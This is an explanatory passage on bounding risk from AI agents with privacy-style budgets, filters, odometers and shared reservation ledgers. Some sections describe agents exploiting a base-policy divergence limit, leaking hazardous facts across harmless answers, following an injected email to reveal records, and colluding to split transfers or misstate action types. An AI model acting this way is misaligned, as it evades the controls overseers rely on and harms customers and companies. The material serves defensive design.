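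They prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator that assigns probability to every computable pattern of behaviour and favours simple ones. When something happens for the first time, the imitator gives a small probability to the people it imitates responding with some simple, harmful strategy, because its past observations can't rule this out. The agent can exploit this by following that strategy. The divergence this takes depends on how short a program can describe the agent's goal and the new event, not on how long the agent acts afterwards. As the agent continues, the imitator assigns the strategy a higher probability, so continuing adds little divergence. A lifetime limit above that one-off amount therefore doesn't prevent the strategy, however long the agent runs.

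The theorem treats an agent's life as one continuous history. With stateless agents, the imitator starts afresh each time, so an agent must diverge by the same amount again in every episode. A tight enough limit on each episode can then block the strategy, but a loose one allows it every time. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model against a base model, Mixtral, and found that the trained model exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose a base policy that asks a human for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute the ideal version, and they did not test an approximation.

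### Leakage of hazardous information

Probability ratios can also measure how much a user learns about something a model should not reveal, such as how to make a weapon. In 2024, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a limit on the total that a user can learn from many harmless-looking answers. Let A be the set of forbidden answers to some question, p(a) the user's belief in answer a beforehand, and p(a | h) the belief after a series of interactions h. The leakage is

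sum over a in A of p(a | h)·ln( p(a | h)/p(a) ).

If a user's belief in the one forbidden answer rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6, or about 1.15. The formula is the same as for KL divergence, except that it counts only forbidden answers, because a user who becomes certain of a harmless falsehood has learned nothing dangerous.

Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single interaction at or below ε, whatever the user asks and whichever of the assumed prior beliefs the user holds. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k interactions leak at most

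kε + a term for the dependence between the answers.

They assume the user can start each interaction in a new context, so the safeguard can't take earlier answers into account. A stateless agent can't take its earlier episodes into account either.

The dependence term is zero if the answers are independent once the forbidden fact is given, as they are when that fact alone determines them. Otherwise it can contain the whole leak. Suppose the secret is a single yes or no. One answer gives a random yes or no, and the other gives only whether the first matches the secret. Each answer alone reveals nothing, so ε can be zero, but the two together reveal the secret. This is another case of completing a set, and adding up the leakage of each answer measured separately gives zero.

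Glukhov and colleagues also describe a safeguard that meets the limit. It passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. To keep the expected leakage at ε, it sets

t = ε / (largest expected leakage of any single interaction),

or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose the largest leakage is 1, and a company wants to keep the total below 0.1 over ten interactions with no dependence. Each interaction can then leak 0.01, so the safeguard passes on only 1% of answers.

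The limit applies to the average leakage, so a single answer can still reveal everything. If the worst answer reveals the whole secret, someone who asks ten times has about a 9.6% chance of getting it. As with the shop's risk of disclosure, the budget limits how often the harm is likely to happen but doesn't reduce its severity.

This safeguard limits honest users as much as attackers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that wherever it applies, the model's expected usefulness falls to a fraction t of what it was, and here t is 1%. A company could apply it only to dangerous subjects, but the guarantee would then depend on recognising every question that could contribute to a forbidden answer.

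A second theorem shows that even a better-designed safeguard can't completely avoid this loss of usefulness. An honest user can learn at most ε, plus an amount that depends on how far the user's question differs from the forbidden one, plus whatever the reply teaches about permitted answers. A toxicologist who needs exactly the forbidden fact can therefore learn no more of it than an attacker can, though one whose question only touches on the subject may still get a useful answer.

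To choose t, the company also needs to know the most a single answer can leak, over every possible question and every assumed prior belief. Testing gives only a lower bound on this maximum, because an untested answer may leak more. If the true maximum is twice the company's estimate, the total leakage can be twice the budget.

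## Keep a running account while charges are still being chosen

The composition theorems work only if the designer knows every charge before the first episode starts, which is rarely possible with agents. If the shop's agent can't find an order, it searches again, and if it finds two customers with the same name, it opens both records. The number of steps it takes and the amount each one puts at risk depend on what it found earlier.

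Rogers and colleagues posed this problem in 2016 with two short programs. In both, an analyst repeatedly asks how many people in a dataset have some property and gets a noisy count with a privacy loss of at most ε. The first program stops after k answers, so basic composition gives a total of kε. The second stops when an answer exceeds some threshold, which could take any number of answers, so no total fixed in advance covers it. Rogers and colleagues proved that if the second program happens to stop after k answers, the analyst can correctly claim a total of at most kε, but claiming the smaller total from advanced composition can be wrong.

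Leaving the charges open is useful. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that an analyst who needs only one more result should be able to use the rest of the budget on it, while one who is struggling should be able to take smaller steps so that the budget lasts longer.

### The game and the two definitions

Rogers and colleagues describe the situation as a game between an adversary, who wants to learn as much as possible, and a curator, who holds a hidden bit b that is 0 or 1. Each round i has two steps:

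1. The adversary picks two neighbouring datasets, xᵢ⁰ and xᵢ¹, two parameters, εᵢ and δᵢ, and an algorithm Mᵢ that is differentially private with those parameters.
2. The curator runs Mᵢ on the dataset that matches the hidden bit and gives the adversary the output.

The adversary can base every choice, including the parameters, on all the earlier outputs. It can in effect stop at any point by choosing εᵢ = δᵢ = 0 for every remaining round, so the maximum number of rounds hardly matters. Rogers and colleagues suggest imagining this maximum as the number of atoms in the universe.

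Let v be everything the adversary has seen by the end. Its privacy loss, Loss(v), compares b = 0 with b = 1 and equals the sum of the losses in the separate rounds. No constant bounds this total, because the adversary may keep choosing new charges. Rogers and colleagues therefore define two tools that track the charges as the adversary chooses them.

An *odometer* turns the parameters chosen so far into a number. It is valid if, against every adversary,

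Pr[ |Loss(v)| > odometer(ε₁, δ₁, …, εₖ, δₖ) ] ≤ δ.

Since the adversary can stop at any round, the running bound on the loss has to hold at whichever round the game ends. Whitehouse and colleagues include this in their definition, which requires that the chance of the loss *ever* exceeding the current bound be at most δ.

A *filter* starts from a budget of ε and δ and returns either "continue" or "halt". It is valid if, against every adversary,

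Pr[ |Loss(v)| > ε and filter(ε₁, δ₁, …, εₖ, δₖ) = continue ] ≤ δ.

Before running each algorithm, the curator adds that algorithm's parameters to the list and consults the filter. If the filter returns "halt", the algorithm never runs. Rogers and colleagues prove that the whole interaction is then differentially private with parameters ε and δ.

### Adding works, but the advanced bound can fail

If every δᵢ is zero, the loss in round i lies between −εᵢ and εᵢ, whatever happened before, so the total loss in any history is at most the sum of its εᵢ. The running sum is therefore a valid odometer, and halting before it exceeds ε is a valid filter. If some δᵢ are positive, the curator adds them up separately and halts before either sum exceeds its limit.

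The tempting shortcut is to do the same with advanced composition. Let V be the sum of the squared charges, ε₁² + … + εₙ². If the designer fixes all the charges in advance, the total loss exceeds

√(2·ln(1/δ)·V) + V/2

with probability at most δ. The shortcut puts the charges that the adversary actually chose into this formula and treats the result as an odometer.

A bound that holds with high probability at a fixed round gives a weaker guarantee when the adversary can wait and stop once the loss exceeds it. Suppose the bound has a 1% chance of failing at round 10 and a 1% chance of failing at round 1,000. Most of the loss at round 1,000 comes from rounds after the tenth, so the two failures are nearly independent. An adversary who can stop at either round therefore has almost a 2% chance of exceeding the bound.

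Rogers and colleagues prove this with an adversary who runs randomised response with the same small ε in every round and stops as soon as the total loss is unusually high. Over n rounds, there are roughly log n moments far enough apart to count as separate chances for this to happen. A valid odometer must therefore replace ln(1/δ) with something like ln(log n / δ), where n is also the number of records in the dataset. With a million records and δ = 10^-9, this raises the main term by about 6%, ignoring constants. They note the gap disappears as δ becomes much smaller than 1/n, the usual choice in privacy. A filter avoids even this increase, because its guarantee has to hold at only one number, the budget.

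### The filter of Whitehouse and colleagues

Rogers and colleagues also built a filter whose bound grows at the same rate as advanced composition, but its constants are large. With a budget of ε = 5 and δ = 10^-5, it allows 41 steps at a charge of 0.1, fewer than the 50 that plain addition allows. Whitehouse and colleagues removed this penalty in 2023. When the steps have no δ of their own, their filter works as follows:

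1. Before the first step, fix ε and δ, and set V to zero.
2. When someone proposes a step, find its charge ε_next, using only what earlier steps have released.
3. Compute V_next = V + ε_next².
4. If √(2·ln(1/δ)·V_next) + V_next/2 is greater than ε, halt without running the step.
5. Otherwise run the step, set V to V_next, and return to line 2.

With ε = 5 and δ = 10^-5, the formula gives 4.97 for 89 steps at 0.1 each and 5.002 for 90, so the filter allows 89. Advanced composition also allows 89 when the designer fixes the number of steps beforehand, so in this case leaving the number open does not reduce how many steps are allowed.

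| Charges, with a budget of 5 | Steps allowed by addition | Steps allowed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 each | 100 | 359 |
| 0.1 each | 50 | 89 |
| 0.1 for 40 steps, then 0.2 each | 40 + 5 | 40 + 12 |
| 1 each | 5 | 0 |

The filter is worse than the plain sum for large charges because it counts their squares. For steps with no δ of their own, the curator can allow a step if either the filter or the plain-sum rule permits it. If the plain sum is at most 5 at the end, the loss can't exceed 5. If only the filter's condition holds, the loss exceeds 5 with probability at most δ.

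This filter uses nearly the same formula that fails as an odometer. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that it is valid using Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, but the inequality behind advanced composition is enough to show the idea. Let S be the total loss so far and t any positive number. The quantity

exp( t·S − V·t(t + 1)/2 )

starts at 1, and its expected value never rises, whatever charge the adversary chooses next. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such quantities, states that the chance of it *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and in every round at once,

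S < ln(1/δ)/t + V·(t + 1)/2.

For a fixed t, the right-hand side is a straight line in V. For a budget of 5, the best choice is t = 5.06, which gives the line 2.28 + 3.03·V. The line reaches 5 when V is 0.899, which is where the filter halts. The adversary gains nothing by choosing when to stop, because the bound holds for all rounds simultaneously.

The curve from advanced composition touches this line at V = 0.899 and lies below it everywhere else. A filter uses only the point where they touch, but an odometer has to give a valid number at every V, so it can't follow the curve.

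Whitehouse and colleagues use the line itself as an odometer, which they call the *filter odometer*. Their *mixture odometer* combines many such lines and, for a constant γ chosen in advance, reads

√( 2·(V + γ)·ln( √((V + γ)/γ) / δ ) ) + V/2.

With δ = 10^-5 and a charge of 0.1 per step, the readings are:

| Steps | Plain sum | Filter odometer, set for 5 | Mixture odometer, γ = 0.1 | Advanced formula, valid only for a number of steps fixed in advance |
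|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 89 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 40 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 20.2 |

No odometer gives the tightest bound throughout. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, a bound that is tighter early has to be looser later, and vice versa. Their third design, the *stitched odometer*, grows most slowly in the long run but gives no finite bound until V passes a chosen minimum.

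A curator can use an odometer as a filter by stopping before its reading exceeds the budget, but this wastes some of the budget. The mixture odometer in the table would stop after 74 steps instead of 89. When δᵢ is positive, these odometers also require each step to meet a slightly stronger guarantee than ordinary differential privacy. The standard conversion to that guarantee doubles εᵢ.

### Exact accounting and the natural filter

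Both the plain sum and V reduce each step to one number, so they often allow fewer steps than an exact calculation of the total loss would. The *natural filter* does this exact calculation for the steps taken so far plus the next one, and continues while the result is within the budget, but it is not valid in general. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026), which both first appeared in February 2026, proved this independently.

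A small example shows how it fails. An analyst wants to know Alice's yes-or-no answer. The budget is ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.375, so any set of results may be at most three times as likely under one answer as under the other, plus 37.5 percentage points. (Such a δ is far too large for real use, but it keeps the arithmetic short.) The first query is randomised response that is correct with probability 3/4. For the second, the analyst may choose between:

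- **Query A**, the same randomised response again
- **Query B**, which reveals Alice's answer outright with probability 0.375 and otherwise reveals nothing

The exact total just fits the budget whether the analyst always follows with A or always follows with B. The natural filter therefore permits either one, whatever the first result was.

Now the analyst chooses A after a first "yes" and B after a first "no". Consider the results "yes, then yes" and "no, then a revealed yes". The probability of getting one of these two results is 65.6% (9/16 + 1/4 × 0.375) if Alice's answer is yes and 6.25% (1/16) if it is no. The budget allows at most 56.25% (3 × 6.25% + 37.5%) when her answer is yes, so the analyst has exceeded it even though every check passed.

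The filter measures only the path the analyst took, so it misses what the analyst gains by choosing the second query to suit the first result. The analyst gains from this choice because each query is better in some respect. A gives moderate evidence every time, while B occasionally gives certainty. After a "yes", moderate evidence is enough to make the analyst confident, but after a misleading "no", only certainty helps much.

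Regehr and colleagues show that the natural filter is valid for every budget if all the possible combinations of steps can be ranked. One combination ranks at or above another if someone could produce the second's output from the first's by adding randomness. Leaving aside some degenerate cases, they prove that a family of steps without such a ranking makes the filter fail for some budget. Their results include these cases:

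| Permitted steps | Budget | Is the natural filter valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from a normal distribution | Any | Yes |
| Reveal everything with probability δᵢ, otherwise nothing | Any | Yes |
| Up to two steps, each with some εᵢ and no δᵢ | Any | Yes |
| Three or more such steps | Any | Fails for some budgets |
| Steps with both εᵢ and δᵢ | ε and δ | Fails for some budgets |

Tran and colleagues show that it also fails for noisy calculations on random samples of the records, the main tool for training machine-learning models privately. Their proof that a ranking is necessary assumes a smoothness condition that doesn't generally hold for discrete noise. Regehr and colleagues' result also covers discrete noise, including the rounded distributions that accounting software uses.

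Regehr and colleagues also limit how badly the natural filter can fail. For up to k steps whose losses are symmetric between the two datasets, the interaction is still differentially private with parameters χ·(ε + 1) and χ·δ, where χ is at most a constant times

( log k + log(1 + 1/ε) ) · log(1/δ).

For k = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, this expression is about 87, not counting the unspecified constant. The theorem therefore rules out unlimited failure, but its guarantee is too weak for a designer to use at these settings. Nobody yet knows whether χ has to grow with k.

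Their replacement, the *residue filter*, keeps track of what remains of the budget instead of what the analyst has used. After permitting a step, it chooses a new budget such that

(cost of the step) combined with (new budget) is within (old budget).

Any filter that follows this rule is valid. In Alice's case, the new budget can't leave room for both A and B, because their combined danger doesn't fit. The filter has to set what it will allow next before the first result comes out.

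Regehr and colleagues built a residue filter for budgets defined by a normal distribution. A budget of μ requires telling two neighbouring datasets apart to be at least as hard as telling a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. These budgets combine by adding their squares. A step with ε = 0.1 uses about 0.0157 of μ² under the older filter for these budgets and about 0.01 under the new one, provided the remaining budget is large compared with the step. With small steps and a large budget, the new filter allows about 57% more steps on average, nearly as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance.

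Tran and colleagues propose a different replacement for calculations on random samples, an approximate filter. It relies on their proof that the total loss approaches a normal distribution even when the analyst adapts. In a simulation of 10 billion runs with a 10% sampling rate, the approximation underestimated the loss. It becomes accurate only when the sample is a very small or very large share of the data, so at ordinary rates it provides an estimate rather than a guarantee.

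### What an agent's charge has to be

For an agent, the steps are actions or episodes, and the curator is the software that decides whether each one goes ahead. A filter's guarantee carries over only if each charge is a true upper bound, known before the action and valid given everything that has happened so far. In the game, the adversary can choose any εᵢ, but the algorithm must satisfy it. An agent's own "low risk" label doesn't guarantee such a bound, so the charge has to come from outside the agent.

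The charge for a refund is easy to set in advance, since the software can read the amount before paying it. For a call to a paid service, the software can reserve the highest possible price. The charge for disclosure risk is harder to set. A rate of 0.1% measured on ordinary conversations is not a valid charge after the agent has read an email containing instructions to reveal customer records. The shop would need to use a higher bound for such conversations or block them.

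The shop can correct a charge for money afterwards, but it leaves charges for risk unchanged. If the agent reserves $50 and pays $20, the other $30 can go back into the budget because the shop knows exactly how much it spent.

The check also has to include the next action. If a customer has received $190 of a $200 monthly limit, a rule that counts only past refunds lets the agent pay another $50, bringing the total to $240. Checking after each action doesn't prevent this either, because the agent has already paid.

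Which formula to use depends on the harm:

| Harm | Continue only if, with the next charge included |
|---|---|
| Money or staff time | The sum of the charges is at most B |
| Chance of at least one disclosure | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) is at most R |
| Drift from a trusted policy, with a limit on the probability ratio in both directions | √(2·ln(1/δ)·V) + V/2 is at most ε |

The second rule is the natural filter for steps that reveal everything or nothing, which is one of the cases where the natural filter is valid. The rule remains valid when the shop chooses each pᵢ after seeing earlier conversations, as long as pᵢ bounds the risk given that history. When the limit is small, it allows only slightly more conversations than adding the risks does. Under a 50% limit, with a risk of 0.1% per conversation, adding allows 500 conversations and the second rule allows 692.

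For the third rule, the trusted policy could again be the shop staff's replies. With a factor of e^0.1 per episode and a budget of e^5 for any combined outcome, the rule allows 89 episodes instead of 50, but an outcome's probability may exceed the limit set by the budget by up to 10^-5.

The argument behind the third rule also helps with harm that the shop can't see at the time, such as bad advice that costs customers money. Suppose the software can bound both the largest possible cost bᵢ of each conversation and its average cost μᵢ, given what has happened so far. The shop then fixes two budgets in advance, M for the sum of the averages and W for the sum of the bᵢ², and stops before either runs out. Except with probability δ, the total cost stays below

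M + √( W·ln(1/δ)/2 ).

With M = $5,000, W = 2,500,000 and δ = 10^-5, the limit is $8,794, the same as for 1,000 conversations that each cost at most $50 and $5 on average. But the shop no longer has to commit to 1,000 identical conversations. A riskier one, with a $100 maximum and a $10 average, uses $10 of M and 10,000 of W, as much of W as four ordinary ones. The shop needs two separate budgets because a single formula that mixes both sums could fail the same way the odometer shortcut does.

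### What the filter can see

A filter can stop a dangerous step only if it can recognise it in time. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* measures how much this is worth by comparing filters that know only the rules for choosing steps with filters that also see each chosen step before it runs. In one construction, each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting an algorithm that reveals the entire database. With δ = 10^-9, a filter that sees the selected algorithm can allow at least 631 releases on average, because it halts just before the dangerous one. A filter that knows only the rules can allow at most 1.001. (These averages leave out the longest runs, up to a probability of δ, since differential privacy doesn't control what happens in them.)

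The constructed case is extreme, but agents often behave similarly, with long stretches of harmless actions and an occasional request to export every customer record. Software that reads each planned action can charge little or nothing for the harmless ones and stop the agent at the export. Software that has only a list of the agent's tools must charge for every action as if it might be the export.

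Using earlier results as well can help further. In a second construction, most rounds happen to reveal nothing, and a filter that uses the results allows at least 415 releases on average, compared with at most 1.54 for one that uses only the chosen algorithms. But such filters need care, because *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows that an obvious version lets a small risk of total disclosure recur until the disclosure happens.

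### When to use a filter and when an odometer

If the shop has promised a limit, it needs a filter, because an odometer doesn't block anything. When a dashboard shows that Alice's risk has reached 0.9%, the agent can still open her record again, and by the time someone reads 1.1%, her risk has already passed the limit.

An odometer is useful before a limit has been set. During a trial, the shop may not know how many conversations a typical customer needs, and a filter with a guessed budget would cut some of them off needlessly. The shop can let the trial run and report the reading whenever it ends. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) explains that odometers can support this kind of guarantee, which applies after the fact to what happened. The reading may be higher than anyone would have accepted beforehand, so the trial should use data and permissions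 for which the shop could accept a reading that high.

A shop can also run a filter and an odometer on the same ledger. The filter enforces the promised limit, and the odometer lets staff see the limit approaching early enough to arrange another way of serving Alice before the agent has to turn her away. The warning level can be rough, but the filter's budget has to stay fixed. If staff raise the budget each time the odometer approaches it, the final budget depends on earlier results, and the filter's guarantee no longer applies.

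## Account for agents that act at the same time

A filter protects a budget only if each check includes every earlier charge. When agents act at the same time, a check can miss a charge that another agent is about to record. In the earlier example of a customer who has $50 left and opens two chats at once, the two copies of the agent, A and B, can act in this order:

1. A reads the balance, $50.
2. B reads the balance, $50.
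3. A pays $50 and records a new balance of $0.
4. B pays $50 and records a new balance of $0.

The customer receives $100, but the ledger shows a balance of zero, so nobody who looks at it will notice the overspending. Database engineers call this a *lost update*. The textbook *Concurrency Control Chapter* describes the same pattern, in which two transactions both read a value before either writes it. If the software subtracts each $50 from the stored balance instead of overwriting it, the ledger ends at −$50, which reveals the overspending but doesn't prevent it.

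In Khan's reproduction of this race, three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call to the model used 23. Each agent found enough budget left for its own call, but together they used 69. A test with a budget large enough for all three calls would not reveal the fault.

### Reserve, confirm, cancel

A lock that lasts for the whole action would prevent the race, but every copy would then have to wait while another one talks to its customer. It is enough to lock the ledger for the moment it takes to set money aside:

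1. **Reserve.** Before the agent acts, the software adds the most the action could cost to everything already spent or reserved. If the sum is within the budget, it records the reservation. Otherwise it refuses. Nothing else can change the ledger during this step.
2. **Act.** The agent pays the refund or places the order.
3. **Confirm or cancel.** If the action took place, the software replaces the reservation with the actual cost. If it did not, the software removes the reservation.

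When B asks for $50, A's reservation already counts against the budget, so the software refuses. As long as no action costs more than its reservation, the total can't exceed the budget, whatever order the agents act in. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software layer that agents run on, distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check that sets nothing aside. Such a check can save an agent a wasted attempt, but it doesn't prevent the race.

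Mohammadi proposes a separate ledger for each agent, each *workflow* (a group of agents doing one kind of job) and the owner. A charge has to fit in all three. Suppose agents A and B handle the shop's refunds and agent C handles its replacement orders. The table shows the total dollars spent or reserved after each step.

| Step | A | B | C | Refunds | Replacements | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
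| *Limit* | *100* | *100* | *100* | *150* | *150* | *200* |
| A reserves 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B asks for 80: refused | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B reserves 50 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| C asks for 90: refused | 80 | 50 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| A pays only 60 and confirms | 60 | 50 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| C reserves 90 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| B's refund never starts, so B cancels | 60 | 0 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

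B's request for $80 fits B's own limit but would take refunds to $160. C's first request fails, although its workflow has spent nothing, because it would bring the shop's total to $220. The software has to check all the levels and record the charge in a single step. If it recorded the charge at one level and the check at the next level then failed, money would stay reserved at the first level for an action that never happens. In Zhang's design, a charge also counts against every process above the agent that makes it, so an agent can't gain budget by starting helpers.

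The difficult case is an action with an unknown outcome, such as a refund request that the payment service never answers. If the shop cancels the reservation but the refund went through, the ledger understates what was spent. If the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice. Zhang's software releases a reservation only when the action definitely never started. Otherwise, the full amount stays charged unless there is a better measurement of the cost, and the software does not repeat the action automatically, even after a crash.

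Agents can also crash while holding reservations. Mohammadi suggests letting old reservations expire, but this is safe only if the reserved action can no longer happen. If a reservation for a $50 refund expires after an hour and the payment service completes the refund later, the shop may already have promised that $50 to someone else.

Reserving the highest possible cost also leaves part of the budget unused. In Khan's test, each agent had to reserve 31 units for a call that cost 23. With a budget of 60, the ledger admitted one agent and refused two, although two calls would have cost only 46. A refused agent could have succeeded by waiting for the first call to finish, since 23 spent plus 31 reserved is 54. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. A nearly exact estimate is possible but takes one to two seconds per call. Reservations based on the usual output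 cap may be too low for models that reason at length before they answer, because the cap doesn't limit the hidden reasoning, which the customer also pays for.

Privacy budgets can use the same cycle. In *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021) added the cycle to Kubernetes, a system that assigns computing jobs to machines. A job that trains a model on personal data allocates privacy budget before starting and consumes it while running. The system makes each budget available gradually, so that early jobs can't take all of it. Luo and colleagues point out that consumed privacy budget never comes back, unlike a processor, which is free again when a job ends. Likewise, the shop can cancel a disclosure charge only if the conversation never started.

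### Concurrent composition

The composition theorems so far cover private algorithms that each give one answer. An *interactive mechanism* answers a series of questions about a dataset and may keep hidden state between answers. For example, the sparse vector technique compares counts with a secret noisy threshold and reports only whether each count is above it. Its total privacy loss is a fixed ε, no matter how many questions it answers until the first "yes". If ε is 0.1, the total for a thousand such questions is 0.1, while adding up a separate loss for each question would give about 100.

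*Concurrent composition* means combining several such mechanisms when someone can switch back and forth between them. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) explains why this is harder than using them one after another. Someone can query the first mechanism, then the second, and then use what the second revealed to choose new queries for the first. A proof that the first is safe against people who query only that mechanism doesn't obviously cover this. The same problem arises in cryptography with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) notes that standard versions of these proofs can stop being zero-knowledge when several run at once.

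Vadhan and Wang, who introduced the problem for differential privacy, proved that interleaving mechanisms does not change the overall privacy guarantee when every δ is zero. They showed that, for any two neighbouring datasets, a program can imitate an entire mechanism using only one randomised response about which dataset is the real one, whatever questions it is asked. Ten interleaved mechanisms therefore reveal no more than ten randomised responses, which the ordinary composition theorems already cover.

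For positive δ, they had only a weaker bound. For ten mechanisms with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-6 each, that bound gives a total δ of about 1.6 × 10^-5, compared with 10^-5 from basic composition. Lyu (2022) closed this gap in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* and concluded that an adversary gains nothing by interleaving questions to mechanisms that run independently. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023) extended the result to filters and odometers in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*. Any filter valid for single answers is also valid for interleaved interactions, even if the analyst keeps starting new interactions and chooses their charges along the way.

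These filters deduct the full amount for an interaction when it launches. An odometer's reading doesn't change between launches, however many questions the analyst asks. The shop would therefore deduct from Alice's disclosure budget when a conversation that can open her record begins, and deduct enough to cover everything the conversation might do. If ten such chats open together, the shop makes all ten deductions before the first reply. If it deducted for each message instead, all ten could start within the budget and then exhaust it halfway through.

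The theorems apply only if each mechanism's guarantee holds against every possible questioner, including one who is talking to all the other mechanisms. A measured disclosure rate doesn't meet this condition if an attacker can learn in one chat which phrasing works and use it in the next.

Henzinger and colleagues extended the theorems to data that changes during the interaction, with an exception for disjoint composition, where each person's data goes to only one mechanism. The combined guarantee there normally equals the weakest individual guarantee. For interleaved mechanisms, this holds if every δ is zero or the data is fixed when each mechanism starts, but it fails if δ is positive and data can arrive later.

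The shop could run into this exception. Suppose the agent in each new chat has an independent 0.1% chance of being faulty, meaning that it prints any record it opens. An attacker opens 1,000 chats, uses harmless questions to look for a faulty one, and asks for Alice's record only there. Her ledger shows a risk of 0.1% because her record has been opened once, but the attacker had a 63% chance of getting at least one faulty chat. The shop can prevent this by deciding, before the agent's first reply, which record the chat may open, for instance by making customers log in.

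### A simulated fleet of purchasing agents

Mohammadi simulated how much a shared ledger would help a company with 50 purchasing agents, one for each product line. The company tolerates a loss of $250,000 in a trading day. Each agent has a limit on how often it may order and can spend up to $50,000 per order, though a typical order is worth about $15,000. If the company has to undo an order, it recovers 75% of the value on average. For 5% of the day, a price alert makes every agent a hundred times as likely to order.

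The ledger charges each order 52% of its value, because the loss stays at or below that share in 95% of cases. This is a value-at-risk, so the total risk can exceed the sum of the charges. Mohammadi ran each version 300 times and measured the average loss as a multiple of what the company tolerates:

| Control | Agents | Loss relative to tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each agent | 10 | Within tolerance |
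| Limits on each agent | 50 | 2.4 |
| Limits on each agent | 200 | 9.7 |
| Limits on each agent | 1,000 | 48 |
| Halt once losses reach the tolerance, with no delay | 50 | 1.03 |
| The same, with losses visible after 50 steps | 50 | 2.2 |
| Shared ledger | 10 to 1,000 | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, even though every order obeyed its local limits. It never did so with the ledger. The figure of 0.48 follows from the prices. A full ledger holds orders worth $250,000 / 0.52, or about $481,000. An average loss of 25% on those orders is about $120,000, which is 0.48 of $250,000.

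The rule that halts the fleet, a *circuit breaker*, acts on losses that have already happened, so it can't stop the orders that caused them. The alert lasts 50 of the day's 1,000 steps, so a 50-step delay lets the whole burst through. A reservation counts the possible loss before the agent places the order, so the delay doesn't matter.

Mohammadi also tested agents that collude to split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the local cap. The local limits let the full amount through, while the ledger stopped it at $459,000. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced that total to $200,000, though such a limit does little to stop an attacker who can create fake identities.

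The ledger also blocked useful work. It let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it. Once the alert had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait until it renewed. Doubling the budget admitted more of the burst, but the company then exceeded its tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Three other measures recovered some of the lost work:

- **Separate workflow budgets.** When one workflow misbehaved, a cap of 60% of the budget on it raised the share of another workflow's orders that got through from 48% to 89%.
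- **Limited exceptions.** Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra orders per period restored 93% of the work after the alert, and added $75,000 of approved exposure.
- **Renewal.** Resetting the budget each period let work resume but, as noted earlier, also let most of a slow campaign through. Mohammadi also tried a single ledger across three periods, with one and a half times the tolerance, and describes it as either an outage or no restriction at all.

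All these results depend on correct charges. When the ledger charged half the right amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs, nearly the same as with a doubled budget, because halving every charge doubles what the ledger admits. Charging four times the right amount kept the company safe but let through only 5% of the proposed value. Overcharging is easier to correct because staff notice refused orders, while nothing in the ledger shows that a charge is too low.

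The ledger also failed when agents could misstate the type of action they were taking. Colluding agents that declared final transfers to be refundable moved $1.0 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi proposes that trusted software determine the type from the tool and the request, and charge unrecognised actions at the highest matching rate.

In the most important failure, every agent was honest and every charge was correct for an ordinary day. The alert also made orders harder to undo, so the company recovered 25% of their value instead of 75%. The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed a total within the budget. If all $481,000 of admitted orders lost 75% of their value, the loss would be about $361,000, or 1.4 times the tolerance. Raising the charges after the alert helped only if the software reacted almost immediately.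 With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not reacting.

This simulation uses constructed prices, and Mohammadi chose the size of the alert and the recovery rates, so the multiples of 2.4 and 48 aren't estimates for real companies. The mechanism does carry over. Limits on each agent allow a total that grows with the fleet, while a ledger keeps total *charges* within the budget. Whether losses also stay within the budget depends on the prices.

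### Why copies of one model are not independent

Copies of a model have the same weights and often the same instructions. Each copy chooses its words partly at random and independently of the others, but the probabilities depend on what it reads. Two copies that read the same alert therefore have the same chance of placing an order. If that chance is close to 100%, both will nearly always place one.

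Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether this happens outside the simulation. In τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, runs on the same task agreed on which outside actions to take far more often than by chance. This is weak evidence of shared faults, because agents that correctly follow the same request should also agree.

The AgentDojo runs are more informative because agents with different tasks met the same hostile instruction. Across 35 such instructions, agents given the same instruction took the same kind of outside action in an average of 84% of runs, and in 48% for the instruction with the least agreement. The analysis sorts actions into broad kinds such as "send" and "pay", so some of this agreement may come from the tasks. Even so, a designer who treats those runs as independent would badly underestimate the chance that most of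 a fleet fails together.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

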